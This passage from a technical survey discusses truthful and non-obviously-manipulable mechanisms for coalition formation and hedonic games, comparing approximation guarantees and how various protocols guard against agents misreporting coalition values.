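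Flammini, Monaco and Zhang measured how much of the best total a mechanism must give up to make honesty a dominant strategy. Their results for *n* agents compare the best possible total with the total that the mechanism guarantees, so 1 is perfect and 2 means half of the optimum:

| Scores that agents may give | Sum of scores | Sum divided by coalition size |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from −1 to 1 | No finite ratio | No finite ratio |
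| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | *n*/2 |
| −1, 0 or 1 | At least *n* − 2, at most of order *n*² | At least about 2, at most of order *n* |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | Between 6/5 and 2 |

Choosing coalitions at random does not help in the first row. The perfect results are less impressive than they look, because the mechanism can put all agents in one group without asking for their scores if no agent dislikes another and payoffs are sums of scores. The mechanism behind the upper limits in the third row is truthful but very wasteful, since it forms at most one pair and leaves every other agent on its own. If ten agents all gave one another a score of 1, the best total would be 90 and this mechanism would achieve 2.

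A more useful mechanism handles scores of 0 or 1 when payoffs are divided by coalition size. It pairs the agents to maximise the total reported score, breaks ties in a fixed order and always achieves at least half of the optimum.

Agents cannot all join one large group when teams have a maximum size. Flammini, Monaco and Zhang report that Wright and Vorobeychik (2015) add such limits for agents with only positive scores, and also try to keep agents from envying one another's teams. The 2015 paper's main mechanism performed well in experiments but has no theoretical guarantee of quality.

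Recent research aims to make lies that benefit the liar hard to recognise, since some may remain possible. A mechanism is "not obviously manipulable" if no lie improves an agent's best or worst possible outcome across all the reports the others might make. In the two-agent example, if scores can be any number, agent 2 could end up paired or alone whatever it reports. The mechanism that maximises the total is therefore not obviously manipulable, even though agent 2 gains by lying when agent 1's score is 0.5.

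Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, proved that when scores are unrestricted, no mechanism that maximises agents' total utility is obviously manipulable. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, some of these mechanisms are obviously manipulable, but suitable tie-breaking prevents this. If agents can only give scores of 1, 0 or −*x*, the result depends on *x*. With ten agents, every such mechanism is obviously manipulable when *x* is above 1 but below 17.

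Finding the optimum in these games is computationally hard, so Ferraioli and colleagues also looked for fast mechanisms that pass the test. They found one that guarantees half of the optimum in fractional games and one that guarantees 1/*n* of it in additively separable games. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can improve on the second guarantee, even if all agents are honest.

*Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences* (Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio, 2025) studies agents that divide the others into friends and enemies and care first about having many friends. It presents a fast mechanism that is not obviously manipulable and guarantees roughly a quarter of the optimum. The best known deterministic mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy guarantees only a fraction inversely proportional to the number of agents. If agents care first about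 avoiding enemies, every mechanism that finds the optimum is obviously manipulable.

The test would offer little protection against agent 1. Suppose the other coalitions' values could be anything and agents 2 and 3 report honestly. Whether agent 1 reports 10 or 0 for {2,3}, its worst outcome is working alone and earning 1, and its possible earnings in {1,2} are unlimited. The lie therefore counts as "not obvious", although it never hurts agent 1 and sometimes helps. If everyone knows that {1,2} is worth at most 8, {1,3} at most 6 and the full group at most 8, the same lie becomes obvious, because an honest agent 1 would always end up alone.

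A stricter requirement, risk-averse truthfulness, rules out any lie that sometimes helps the agent and never hurts it, which would include agent 1's. But Ferraioli and colleagues proved that in hedonic games with both positive and negative scores, no mechanism that meets this requirement can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum.

### Which protocols address lies about other agents' coalitions?

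Several of these protocols keep agents from directly misstating the value of a rival coalition by never asking them about it. The exceptions are those in which agents calculate, check or judge something on behalf of others:

| Protocol | What an agent can misreport | Can this change a rival coalition's reported value? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for shared tasks | Its own tasks | No | Not needed |
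| KCA | Its contribution to its own coalitions | No | Not needed |
| Demange's core selections | What its own coalitions are worth to it | No | Not needed |
| Hedonic mechanisms | Its scores for other agents | No | Not needed |
| DCG and N-DCA | Values of its own coalitions | No | Not needed |
| DCVC | Values in its calculation share | Yes | None |
| SICVC | Values of its own coalitions, and checks on others | Yes, by disputing a correct value | A second report, but no rule for settling disputes |
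| Trusted kernel-based formation | Its costs and task values, its calculations, and other agents' reliability | Yes, through calculations and reliability reports | A majority for calculations, and only the liar's uncertainty for reliability |
| Ramchurn and colleagues' task allocation | Its costs and all agents' reliability | Yes, through reliability reports | Payments that depend on success |

Even when a protocol restricts the questions it asks, someone still has to turn the agents' answers into coalition values. A trusted coordinator can do this. In *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), agents form groups to train a shared AI model without pooling their data. The coordinator knows or estimates each group's benefits and costs and sets payments to keep the groups stable. The paper describes this as "not a truthful direct mechanism", since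 it does not ask agents for private information, and leaves extending it into one to later work. In its experiments, small errors in the estimated values mattered when payments nearly balanced.

Letting outsiders calculate a coalition's value raises a separate problem of confidentiality, even if they are honest. Payne and Riley point out that an agent may need confidential data about the coalition's members to do the calculation, and the members might not want a competitor to have it.

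Blankenburg and colleagues' majority rule comes closest to stopping agent 1's original lie. If all three agents use the same reports to calculate what {2,3} can earn, agents 2 and 3 both get 10 and outvote agent 1, which claims 7. But every agent then has to calculate every value, so a group of 25 would carry out about 839 million calculations instead of the 34 million needed when they share the work. Having only three agents calculate each value would reduce that to about 101 million, but any two of the three could then agree on a false figure.
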